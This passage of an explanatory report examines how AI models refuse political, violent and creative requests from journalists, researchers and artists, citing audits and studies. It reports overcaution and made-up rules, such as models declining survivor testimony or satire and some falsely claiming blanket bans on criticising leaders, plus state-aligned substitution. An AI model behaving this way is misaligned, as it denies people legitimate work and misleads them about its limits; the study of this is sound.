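The overall averages imply that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, which are missing from the table, refused more often than most of the models in it.

Flyers and limericks are closer to a satirist's or campaigner's work than to a reporter's. Most models refused flyers more often than poems, and some of their replies mentioned the risks of protest. The study doesn't show whether the same gap would appear if a reporter asked for a factual summary of executions in Saudi Arabia.

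The results for violence were different. One prompt asked for an argument that violence against a leader or institution was justified, and another asked for a satirical limerick "depicting or endorsing" such violence. Across both prompts, models refused 94% of requests for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones, so local law made no significant difference. Grok 4 Fast wrote the limerick most often, but only 35% of the time.

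The contrast with the ordinary limerick is striking for comedians, but the figures don't measure over-refusal. A provider could reasonably refuse a poem that endorses violence against a living president but allow one in which the president loses a boxing match. Either poem would have fit the prompt, so the results don't show whether models would accept a request for only the boxing match.

### Rules that models made up

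Some models cited general rules in their refusals but did not follow them consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and all five for one against the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. It sometimes said that it did not produce such material about any political leader. When it refused a flyer against Turkey's president, it added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III.

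Gemini 3 Pro likewise refused to write a flyer against Xi on the grounds that it does not criticise world leaders, but it wrote every flyer requested against Trump. In other replies it cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, although the Oversight Board had sent its requests from Australia. As far as the Board could tell, the general rules against criticising leaders did not exist. A reporter who believed they did might tell an editor that the product bans all criticism of politicians, and the newsroom might give up on work the model would have done.

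The Board says it can't determine why the models treated the places differently. Training data, later safety training and deliberate restrictions could all have contributed. Local law doesn't fully explain the differences, because Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protection of free speech.

Some separate evidence suggests that training data matters. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that compared chatbots' answers across languages. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers attribute such differences to text that governments have influenced, though they found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. Several AI companies did not immediately reply to Tang's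 questions about the Oversight Board's findings.

The Board's test also differs from what most users experience. The Board sent all its prompts in English through an API, the interface programmers use to connect their software to a model, and switched off the extra safety filters that the cloud services offered. A consumer app with its filters on could refuse more prompts.

### The web chat and the API

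An editor may try a model in its web chat and then buy a newsroom tool that uses the same model through an API. In *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested whether a model gives the same answers through web chat and API. In October 2025, they used both to give Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 100 statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects.

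The study's headline figures come from GPT-4o, which compared each pair of answers and judged which was more moderated, meaning more filtered or restricted. It judged the web answer more moderated in 18% of cases for both products, and the API answer more moderated in 9% of cases for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. It found no difference in the rest. These figures are not refusal rates, although the study's summary could give that impression.

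Other judges saw the same answers very differently:

| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers working together | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

All three judges found the web chat stricter more often than the API, which is some evidence of a real difference, but its size is very uncertain. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that the web and API answers differed in only ten cases for Gemini and four for ChatGPT. The statements ranged from "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" to "I hate Jews!" There were no harmless ones for comparison, so the results don't measure how much legitimate work either route blocks.

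The API and web versions also differed in answer length, which has little to do with safety. Gemini's API answers were 34% longer than its web answers, while ChatGPT's web answers were almost twice as long as its API answers.

A trial in the web chat is weak evidence of how a tool built on the API will behave, and vice versa. A newsroom would learn more by testing the exact product it plans to buy with its own interview transcripts and court documents, because the company that built the tool may have added restrictions.

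### Separating safety from censorship

When a model refuses a political request, the refusal may prevent harm or protect someone in power. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to tell the two apart in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from posts that X, formerly Twitter, had removed or withheld. The other half were questions sensitive in China that a model had rewritten to fit other countries.

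The researchers first measured how often each model fully refused these prompts, a rate they call R<sub>r</sub>. They then had GPT-4o extract the topics from each prompt and asked the models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. This second question requests nothing harmful, so they counted a refusal to answer it as censorship and called the rate R<sub>c</sub>. From the two rates they calculated what they call susceptibility:

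S = 1 − R<sub>c</sub> / R<sub>r</sub>

GPT-4o refused 37.4% of the original prompts but only 7% of the questions about topics, which left out the explicit request. Its refusal rate fell by about 81%, giving a susceptibility of about 0.81. For Llama 3.3 70B, refusals fell from 32.5% to 0.9%. For a version of DeepSeek R1 they fell only from 25.8% to 11.8%, and the researchers read this smaller drop as a stronger sign of censorship. The highest censorship rate, 26.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, is unreliable because 87% of that model's replies were unusable.

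The method doesn't cleanly separate the two motives. A model with crude safety training might refuse any question about terrorist recruitment, whichever government it concerned, and the formula would count that as censorship. A model that answered every question with a government's preferred account would appear free of censorship, because Yadav and colleagues set aside selective framing. The measure would therefore miss DeepSeek's substituted text about Taiwan. The paper also interprets its numbers inconsistently. Its introduction treats a fall in refusals as a sign of censorship, while its results treat the remaining refusals as censorship.

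In a second test, researchers erased the internal signal for politics in two small open-weight models while trying to leave the rest of each prompt's meaning intact. The refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9.4% for OLMo 7B. This suggests that political content was itself a strong trigger for refusals in the Llama model. But the same operation made a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, stop working altogether, so it can damage more than the political signal. Outsiders also can't perform it on a closed commercial model.

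A simpler check is to make the same request about different countries, which a reporter could do in a few minutes. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen 2.5 32B, a Chinese model, refused to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle in support of Taiwan's claim to sovereignty, but helped with a parallel request about France and the European Union. The Oversight Board's study takes the same approach.

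Changing the country in a request can show that a system treats countries unequally, but usually not why. Protest material can put people in more danger in Saudi Arabia than in Chile, so a cautious developer and a censor could produce the same pattern of refusals. The evidence of censorship is strongest for DeepSeek. Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek refused pages on topics that are sensitive in China and also substituted the state's position.

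### Relying on the same tool next month

Suppose a reporter on a long investigation uses a model to summarise 200 witness statements in March and another 200 in April. If the model becomes more cautious in between, the April summaries may leave out injuries that the March ones would have included. When the reporter compares the two sets, the violence could then seem to have eased.

Metaxa and Engler note that companies may adjust models without announcing it and don't consistently disclose changes to system prompts. A reporter might therefore have no warning of a change, and nobody can find out later what a model would have answered on an earlier date. Reporters can partly protect themselves by saving each answer with its date and the model's name, and by rerunning a few fixed documents before each new batch. They would need to run each document several times, since AI Watchman's single runs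 missed refusals that repeated runs found.

Close monitoring is expensive. Dai and colleagues estimated that running their full set weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300, and that repeating it enough to measure random variation could cost a hundred times as much. A newsroom could test far fewer documents, but someone would still have to read the answers to check for softening.

Two colleagues may also get different answers on the same day, because many chatbots now store facts about their users. Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six systems for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, randomly varying the simulated user's politics. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, while OpenAI's GPT engaged with everyone. On Nazism and climate change, five of the six systems kept the same position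 for every user.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found the opposite pattern in Llama 4 Scout, which refused conservative-seeming users more than four times as often as their counterparts when political questions came with a short biography of the user. Among the five models that refused at least 1% of the questions, refusal rates ranged from 2.4% for GPT-6 Luna to 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 17.9%. None of the biographies described a journalist, so the figures don't show how a reporter's profile would affect the answers.

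A product's reputation for permissiveness is also an unreliable guide to how often it will refuse. Grok 4 Fast never refused the Oversight Board's requests for critical flyers and poems. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested whether models treat political sides evenly and found that the newer Grok 4.3 refused 10% of requests, the most of five leading models, while GPT-5.5 refused 1%. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and versions differed, but a newsroom that chose Grok because of the Board's study could get more refusals than it expected.

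An open-weight model is more stable, because the files on a newsroom's own computer don't change unless someone replaces them, but that doesn't make it refuse less. Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models in the Board's study are open-weight, and all three refused far more requests about restrictive governments than about permissive ones. A newsroom running one of them could at least find out once which requests it tends to refuse and plan around them.

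## Refusals recorded in research on violence and extremism

Researchers who use a model to label interviews, posts or news reports sometimes count its refusals, and the counts vary widely. In one project on gun violence, models refused nearly half the requests, while several teams that coded extremist posts or armed conflict mention no refusals.

### Interviews with survivors of gun violence

The most detailed record is a University of Maryland paper, *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether language models could find the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence in their communities. Joseph Richardson, an anthropologist on the team, had interviewed the men between 2013 and 2015, after a trauma centre in the Washington, DC, area treated them for violent injuries. The interviews lasted about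 an hour, and the transcripts averaged 11,500 words.

Three human coders read the transcripts and settled on 11 formal themes, such as masculinity, feelings about retaliation and the aftermath of the injury. The researchers then gave the same transcripts to two small open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted models that could run on university servers, partly to protect the interviews and partly because many groups that work on gun violence can't afford larger ones. In most set-ups they cut each transcript into pieces of about a paragraph and asked the model to list the themes in each piece. They ran 118 experiments, varying the model, how they cut the text and the prompt's wording.

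In one experiment, the models refused 44% of requests on average. The rate varied greatly between set-ups, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The models ignored up to 65% of what some of the men had said.

The models' most common stated reason for refusing was that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. Some replies declined to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence", although the men were describing violence they had survived. Others declined to sexualise or objectify survivors, although no one had asked for this. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, two subjects the original interviews were meant to explore. Most prompts told the model to act as an anthropologist analysing the interviews, but this evidently did not prevent the refusals.

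Zhu and colleagues' tally of the reasons for refusal is rough because they sorted the refusals by keyword. Their keywords for violence, guns and race included "violence", "gun" and "black". Many of the prompts mentioned "gun violence survivors" or "Black men", so a refusal that only repeated the request would have counted under those headings.

Zhu and colleagues also report that explicit words and African American English in the men's speech, above all the n-word, "almost guaranteed refusal", even though the men were not using the word as an insult. They don't give separate refusal rates for passages with and without the word, and they didn't test the same passage with only that word changed, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the dialect or the violence in the passage. If the pattern is real, the men whose speech differed most from standard written English lost the most testimony.

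The experiments with more refusals did not score noticeably worse. In the best run of each model, the first list of themes covered all 11 that the human coders had found. Zhu and colleagues infer that those themes also appeared in the text the models did process. But those two lists contained about 3,000 and 7,000 entries, and a theme counted as found if it matched even one entry, so a match was easy to get. Readers can't tell from the score whether the models found each theme as often as it occurred, or what else the refused passages contained.

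Both models date from 2024 and are tiny by current standards, so the 44% figure does not show how leading models would treat the same transcripts today. It still matters to scholars whose confidentiality rules or budgets limit them to small models on their own machines.

### How selective refusals distort a result

When a model refuses excerpts because of their content, the refusals bias the researcher's results. Random refusals would shrink the sample but, on average, leave the results unchanged.

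Suppose a scholar has 100 interview excerpts, 40 of them graphic, and is studying fear of another attack. This theme appears in 30 of the graphic excerpts and 10 of the others, so its true share is 40%. The model refuses 24 of the graphic excerpts and 6 of the others. Within each group, it refuses excerpts with and without the theme at the same rate.

| Invented example | Excerpts | With the theme | Refused | Answered | Answered, with the theme |
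|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic | 40 | 30 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Not graphic | 60 | 10 | 6 | 54 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 21 |

The scholar finds the theme in 21 of the 70 answered excerpts, or 30%, which is 10 percentage points too low. If the model had instead refused 30% of the excerpts with the theme and 30% of those without it, 70 excerpts would still have remained, but 28 of them would have contained the theme, which gives the correct 40%. Collecting more interviews wouldn't help, because with 10,000 excerpts and the same pattern of refusals, the scholar would still measure 30% and be more confident in it.

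The size of the error follows a simple rule:

error = refusal rate × (theme's share among refused excerpts − theme's share among answered excerpts)

In the example, the theme appears in 19 of the 30 refused excerpts, or about 63%, so the error is 0.30 × (63% − 30%), or 10 points. By the same rule, the error can never exceed the refusal rate, so a model that refuses 0.5% of a collection can shift a percentage by at most half a point. At a refusal rate of 44%, a result could be badly wrong, and a researcher couldn't tell from the answered excerpts alone.

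Refusals are especially likely to distort comparisons between groups. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open-weight models about people with mental health conditions, describing each person as either American or North Korean. In one set of prompts, they asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting the person a room. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In another set, they asked what action to take, and it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Gemma 3 and Mistral did not refuse any prompts.

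Kashif and colleagues ran the replies through seven automatic measures of bias, first without the refusals and then with them. None detected that the model refused more often for some groups than for others. With refusals left out, one word list scored the replies about North Koreans as 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95. A polite refusal contains few biased words, so including refusals made the group that the model refused more often look better treated. The study was about prejudice, but a scholar comparing survivors of violence from two communities could face the same problem.

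Counting refusals takes care. The researchers' program searched for phrases such as "I can't", but in 20 replies about North Koreans the model used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. The program missed all 20 until the researchers corrected for this, and the error almost hid the gap between the two nationalities in the second set of prompts.

### One model, very different refusal rates

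Llama 3.1 8B refused often in these two studies but almost never in a third. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to polish posts on subjects such as abortion and feminism, and to write posts from arguments about subjects such as gun control and the death penalty. Some of the original texts contained hate speech or other offensive content.

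| Study | Task | Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | List the themes in interviews with gun violence survivors | 44% on average (both Llama models together) |
| Kashif and colleagues | Say how one would feel about a person with a mental health condition | 52.5% |
| Kashif and colleagues | Say what action to take concerning such a person | 75.8% |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Polish a post on a contested subject | 0.56% |
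| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Turn an argument into a post | 0.41% |

Eight of the nine models refused between 0.32% and 1.85% of requests to polish posts, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 8.89%. No model refused more than 1.11% of requests to draft posts. The only closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, refused less than 1% of requests on both tasks.

The gap between the studies probably has several causes. Most of the posts were presumably far less graphic than an account of a shooting. Tsirtsis and colleagues also began the reply for five of the models, including Llama, with the words "Final post:", which may have made refusals less likely. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the other four models, which were only instructed to start that way, also refused less than 1% of the time. Scholars can't assume that a model's refusal rate on one task will hold for another.

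Closed models often also come with moderation filters, and therapy transcripts are a useful test of these because clients talk openly about anger, abuse and self-harm. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the method of the television audit to run 258 counselling transcripts through three filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the material, OpenAI's endpoint 2% and Google's ShieldGemma 1%.

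Llama Guard's high rate came mostly from therapists' advice rather than dark material. About 90% of its flags fell under "Specialized Advice", a category for medical, legal and financial advice. Without that category, its rate would have been about 3%, close to those of the other two. A researcher who screened transcripts with Llama Guard could avoid most of the flags by ignoring the category.

Kim and colleagues were more worried about filters missing harmful content. Of the cases that their human annotators considered harmful or inappropriate, OpenAI's endpoint caught 9%, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. These rates are alarming for someone designing an AI therapist, but they also suggest that two of the three filters would rarely interfere with a researcher who only wants to analyse such conversations.

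*CRADLE Bench* (2025), which tests how well models detect mental health crises, used 600 texts that clinicians had annotated. The filter on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked 14 of them (2.3%) as "prohibited content", while most of the other closed models labelled all 600.

*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) asked models to predict the emotions that photographs would arouse in viewers. GPT-4.1 blocked only sexual images and nudity, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked images of mutilated bodies, accident victims, corpses, a bloodied child, and predators eating their prey. A human-rights investigator sorting photographs from a massacre could therefore have used GPT-4.1 but not Gemini 2.5 Flash.

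### Extremism and conflict studies that mention no refusals

Several teams have run violent or hateful text through models and did not mention refusals. Their experience deserves as much weight as the Maryland researchers', particularly because some of their material was at least as offensive.

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) set out to estimate how much extremist speech a large public collection of AI training text contains. They had four open-weight models label 200,000 documents "Yes" or "No" for whether each was extremist, then had GPT-4o mini check the documents marked "Yes". The hits included racist and antisemitic texts and open calls for violence, but the researchers don't describe any model declining to read them.

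The main difficulty was false alarms. When the prompt combined three definitions of extremism, Llama 3.3 70B marked 1,262 documents as extremist, and GPT-4o mini confirmed only 280 of them. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 texts that had passed both stages with another model, Gemma 4. She classified 10 as extremist and 6 as hate speech without an extremist narrative. Some of the others were news reports about extremism.

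In an earlier project, criminologists and computer scientists used closed models. For *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024), Dong, Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 classify 200 tweets that contained keywords associated with the far right or far left. The models had to explain each decision before answering yes or no. The best GPT set-ups outperformed BERT, an older language model that the researchers had trained on labelled tweets. The researchers don't mention refusals in their description of the method.

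Research on armed conflict follows the same pattern. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave small open-weight models 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, including battles, explosions and attacks on civilians. They report results for every model on all 2,000 events, but the models made serious mistakes. In the Cameroon set, Gemma 3 4B labelled 18% of battles between armed groups as violence against civilians, and never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. A human-rights monitor would probably find this worse than a refusal, because the battle enters the database as an attack on civilians with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

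In political event coding, researchers turn news reports into records of who did what to whom. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, sort 1,033 examples into 15 categories, from agreement to assault. The researchers report no refusals, and the scores show that there can't have been many. They counted unusable answers as wrong, but Llama still scored about 0.9 out of 1 on the simpler distinction between cooperation and conflict, which would have been impossible if it had refused 44% of the examples.

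Tests of newer models suggest the same, though on milder material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, repeat text-coding tasks from 14 political science studies. The recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The researchers describe disagreement over ambiguous texts as the main problem and don't mention refusals. Few of the tasks concerned violence, so the results are weak evidence about how the same models would handle survivors' testimony.

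The form of the answer may explain part of the contrast with the gun violence study. Most of these projects asked for a label from a fixed list, often a single word, while the Maryland researchers asked for a list of themes in the model's own words, sometimes with quotations from the interview. A model trained to avoid producing graphic text can answer "Yes" without producing any. None of the studies tested this explanation by changing only the form of the answer.

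Studies that don't mention refusals may still have encountered some. Nikolaev and Mattheis kept only the documents that a model marked "Yes", so a refusal could have been treated as a "No". They acknowledge that they couldn't check for missed documents and present their result as a minimum. A terrorism scholar whose model refuses the first dozen posts may also switch to another before the study begins, and the published paper would then describe only the model that worked.

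### What researchers do with refused material

Each way of handling refusals leads to a different result. In the invented example, the theme's true share is 40%, and the scholar has to decide how to handle the 30 refused excerpts.

| What the scholar does | Excerpts counted | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Drops all 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Retries, and recovers only the 6 that are not graphic | 76 | 29% |
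| Counts all 30 as lacking the theme | 100 | 21% |
| Counts all 30 as containing the theme | 100 | 51% |
| Codes all 30 correctly by hand | 100 | 40% |

Dropping refusals is common and often harmless. Tsirtsis and colleagues did so "to avoid biasing our results", and because most of their refusal rates were below 1%, it could hardly have affected those results. When the refusal rate is high, dropping refusals creates bias. A scholar can sometimes correct for this by weighting. In the example, the theme appears in 75% of the answered graphic excerpts and about 17% of the other answered excerpts. Applying those rates to all 40 graphic and all 60 other excerpts gives the correct overall figure of 40%. The correction works only because the model's refusals depended on how graphic an excerpt was and not on the theme. With real data, the scholar would have to check that assumption by reading some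 of the refused excerpts.

When researchers compare several models, they may drop an item for all of them if any one refuses it. *Visual Affect Analysis* re-scored every model on the reduced set of pictures, which made the comparison fair but left out the most gruesome photographs. *CRADLE Bench* instead gave Gemini two scores, one without the 14 blocked texts and one that counted them as errors, so readers can see how much the blocks affect the result.

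Some researchers record a refusal as if it were the model's answer. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) tested the model on hateful internet memes, and its program recorded every content-policy refusal as "Hateful", on the assumption that hate speech had triggered the filter. If the filter had blocked a meme that quoted a slur to condemn it, the program would have recorded the meme as hateful. Similarly, a study by He and colleagues recorded any unusable answer in a second dataset as "Conflict". This would have made a model look accurate when it refused reports of violence, and would have overstated the amount of conflict when it refused reports of peace talks.

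Retrying refused texts can make the bias slightly worse. The audit of Wikipedia pages found that a model may refuse a text on one attempt and accept it on the next. The texts accepted on a second attempt are likely to be the borderline ones, while the most graphic stay missing. In the example, retrying increases the sample from 70 to 76 excerpts and moves the result further from the truth.

Switching to another model can solve the problem. In the study of North Koreans and Americans, Gemma and Mistral answered every prompt that Llama refused. But models also differ in how they apply a definition. Given the same 200,000 documents and the same combined definition, the four models that Nikolaev and Mattheis used marked between 390 and 1,262 as extremist. If a scholar sends only the refused excerpts to a second model, the graphic excerpts are coded by a different standard from the rest, and a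 difference between the models could look like a difference between graphic and milder testimony. Recoding everything with the second model avoids this. A quicker check is to have both models code a sample that neither refuses and see how often they agree.

Researchers can also change the task so that the model has no reason to refuse. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test for bias after earlier benchmarks struggled because models refused many of their questions. In the new test, models are asked to write a story or explain a term, and are given a photograph as information about the user. No model refused, but the test measures something different from a direct question about the person in the photograph. A scholar who removed the slurs and injuries from a transcript before uploading it would also be studying something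 different, and would have to show that the edited transcript kept the original themes.

Coding the refused material by hand gives the most accurate result, provided that people and the model apply the codes in the same way, but it uses up some of the time the model saved. The Maryland team's human coders spent about 12 hours each on the interviews, while an average machine run took 3.4 hours in total. A scholar who can't read everything could code a random sample of the refused excerpts and use it to estimate the rest. Either way, the model leaves the most distressing passages for people to read, so automation helps least with the emotional burden of the work.

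Kashif and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the refusal rate for each group they compare. They also suggest counting separately any replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer, because in their data these occurred mostly for the Americans, while refusals occurred mostly for the North Koreans.

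## What writers, artists and journalists report, and how they adapt

Professionals can describe things that refusal logs don't record, such as the requests they never make and how an interruption affects a joke or a drawing. In the most useful studies, artists worked with AI tools and then discussed the experience with researchers. A larger study relies on forum posts, and the evidence on journalism is limited to individual cases.

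### Comedians who already used AI

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with 20 professional comedians who performed live and already used AI in their work. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten joined later online sessions. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to write usable material with a chatbot, then filled in questionnaires and joined an hour-long group discussion. The Edinburgh group used GPT-3.5, and the others used their own ChatGPT or Google Bard accounts. Companies have long since replaced these models, so the comedians' complaints describe chatbots as they were in 2023.

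One questionnaire produced a Creativity Support Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a tool supports creative work. The index covers exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration and whether the results were worth the effort. A score of 90 counts as excellent and 50 as mediocre. The comedians' scores averaged 54.6 and varied widely (standard deviation 18.1). Stand-up comedians tended to give lower scores than improvisers and theatre performers.

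The comedians had reasons besides refusals to be disappointed, so the score doesn't measure how much refusals hindered them. Many found the jokes bland, and one participant compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Several thought looser filters would not fix this, since a model lacks life experience and information about the audience.

Participants also complained that refusals and filters got in the way of sexually suggestive material, offensive jokes and dark humour. One comedian, whose act often has dark moments, said the chatbot stopped producing anything dark because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". That is a guess about the cause, but a plausible one, since a bleak first-person joke can look much like a confession without a stage or audience. A safeguard that never made this mistake would probably also miss some people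 in danger, so comedians who joke about their own despair will sometimes be refused.

Another participant asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about a "respectful and inclusive environment". A colleague then asked for one from the perspective of a white man, and the model wrote it. The two prompts came from different people and may have differed in other ways, so this is only anecdotal evidence of unequal treatment. A third comedian could not use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist", both of which someone writing satire about extremists would need, and had to find other words.

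The comedians mainly argued that writers already moderate themselves. A first draft is private, and much of it is too weak or too cruel to perform. The writer later cuts those parts with a particular audience in mind. A chatbot that refuses at the drafting stage makes the cut earlier and without knowing the audience. One participant complained that models do this "before you have a chance to explore", and another wanted performers to control the filter settings.

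This is a good argument about jokes, because an offensive joke does little harm until someone performs or publishes it. It is much weaker for operational help, which can be dangerous as soon as the user has it. It also depends on the user being a writer who will throw away the worst material, which the system can't check.

The results may be biased in both directions. Mirowski and colleagues think comedians who already used AI probably judged the tools more favourably than others would have. But the researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, expected complaints about censorship before they began and asked about moderation in the group discussions. Some participants might not have raised moderation otherwise.

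### Queer artists and the image filter

A later study, *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 queer artists in the United States free use of GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks. The artists included poets, painters, sculptors and a fan-fiction writer. The researchers deployed both models in February 2024 through a website that recorded every prompt, and the artists met online each week to discuss their experience.

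DALL-E 3's moderation rejected 401 of the 2,092 attempts to generate an image, or 19%. This rate doesn't show how often artists are wrongly refused, because most participants seemed more interested in testing or breaking the models than in making art with them. One person made 713 of the attempts, about a third, and 1,499 attempts used a prompt that appeared more than once in the log, partly because artists tried again after a rejection.

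Taylor and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the prompts. "Corpses", "knives", "police", "cop" and "female" were among the words most associated with rejection, while "officer" and "male" were associated with acceptance. The name of the horror artist Junji Ito was associated with rejection, and that of the animation company Studio Ghibli with acceptance. The ranking of any single word is unreliable because the model covered 2,088 words but was fitted to only 2,092 attempts. Caution about copying a named artist could also explain the result for Ito. The finding about police has more support, as one artist who wanted to make pictures critical of the police found that DALL-E 3 rejected even "kindergarten cop".

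Sometimes the artists got a more cheerful picture than they wanted. When one asked for a tornado, DALL-E 3 added butterflies, which the artist took to mean "you have to have hope". Two others used GPT-4 to help with critical letters and found that it made the letters warmer. Taylor and colleagues treat this as a bias in the models' style, separate from the moderation system.

The same artists found the tools useful for more conventional work. A textile artist made sketches for clients, a crochet artist generated reference pictures of knights and minotaurs, and several participants wrote or edited cover letters. An artist who had struggled for weeks to get erotic poetry from GPT-4 concluded that it was "really good at work". An average satisfaction score would have hidden how much their satisfaction depended on the subject.

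Taylor and colleagues propose that users should be able to opt in to reduced moderation of sex and violence, as they can on some search engines and social media sites. The proposal depends on distinguishing offence from harm. If the only problem with a painting of a massacre is that it might upset the person who asked for it, that person's consent solves the problem. An opt-in would also mean that artists don't have to prove their profession.

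A user's consent does not protect other people. A fake sexual picture of a real woman harms her whatever the user has agreed to see, and the researchers want separate policies against such pictures. An opt-in also would not make bomb-making instructions safer, and providers would have to keep children from switching it on. For invented gore in a drawing, though, the proposal directly addresses the most likely objection.

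### Rules, appeals and complaints on Reddit

Most artists have access only to ordinary AI products and are subject to their rules. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago study, examined both these rules and users' experience of them. It began with the late-2024 policies of 14 American text and image tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney.

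All 14 policies prohibited users from trying to get round their restrictions, and 12 made users responsible for what they entered and what the tool produced. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the legal system. Most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked prompts or deleted pictures, so an illustrator who lost a single image usually had no clear way to appeal. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. Many of the policies also did not distinguish between tasks such as conversation and creative writing.

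For the second part of the study, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums devoted to six of these tools for words such as "censor", "refuse" and "appeal". After removing irrelevant results, they had 1,123 posts, written up to October 2024, about moderation in general or during creative work. They read and coded a random sample of 130 posts, along with 3,839 comments.

| What users described | Number of tools, out of six |
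|---|---|
| Tool blocked clearly malicious requests | 6 |
| Users were satisfied with the moderation | 3 |
| Tool ignored the context of a creative task | 6 |
| Tool blocked harmless requests | 5 |
| Tool treated similar requests differently | 5 |
| Tool explained its decisions badly | 5 |
| Rules were unclear | 3 |
| Appeals worked badly | 3 |

The table counts the tools for which each problem was reported, not the people or posts reporting it, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurred. Some of the counts are based on little data. For Perplexity AI, one of the six tools, the sample contained only one post and three comments from its forum.

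Users who complained about context often accepted that their request matched a forbidden category, but objected that the category made no sense for fiction or art. One Midjourney user could not make Halloween pictures because the prompts contained the word "blood". A Claude user writing about a bank robber found that the model would not let the character kick puppies. Others reported trouble with horror and fantasy, and a few complained about historical material, autobiography and jokes. A ChatGPT user pointed out that a medieval story would probably contain fighting and could still be good.

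Models could also soften the fiction they wrote. Another ChatGPT user complained that whenever anything bad happened to the hero of a fight scene, the hero recovered at once and became a role model to everyone. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's training rather than to a filter.

Some users were glad of the restrictions. One, commenting on a blocked request for pornography, was relieved that OpenAI was protecting people from fake pictures that could be used as evidence of adultery. Such comments are notable because the search terms favoured complaints. That bias also makes the sample a poor guide to how common each problem was, and the sample can't be used to separate professionals from hobbyists. The researchers altered some words in the quoted posts to protect users' privacy, so the quotations are not exact.

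At least one of the complaints is partly out of date. Users objected to replies that gave no reason, such as "I can't assist with that request". Li and colleagues examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason and found that 72% used the same sentence. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give a reason, though it is not always the true one.

Gao and colleagues recommend that products show users which check stopped a request and which rule the request may have broken, and that companies publish any lists of banned words. Where a mistake is likely, they prefer a warning, a blurred picture or a modified answer to a complete block. They also suggest adjustable filters, but only for users with no record of malicious use or jailbreak attempts. That condition could exclude the people who need them most. If false alarms count against a user's record, a horror writer will have a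 worse record than someone who writes about gentler subjects.

### Journalists and commentators

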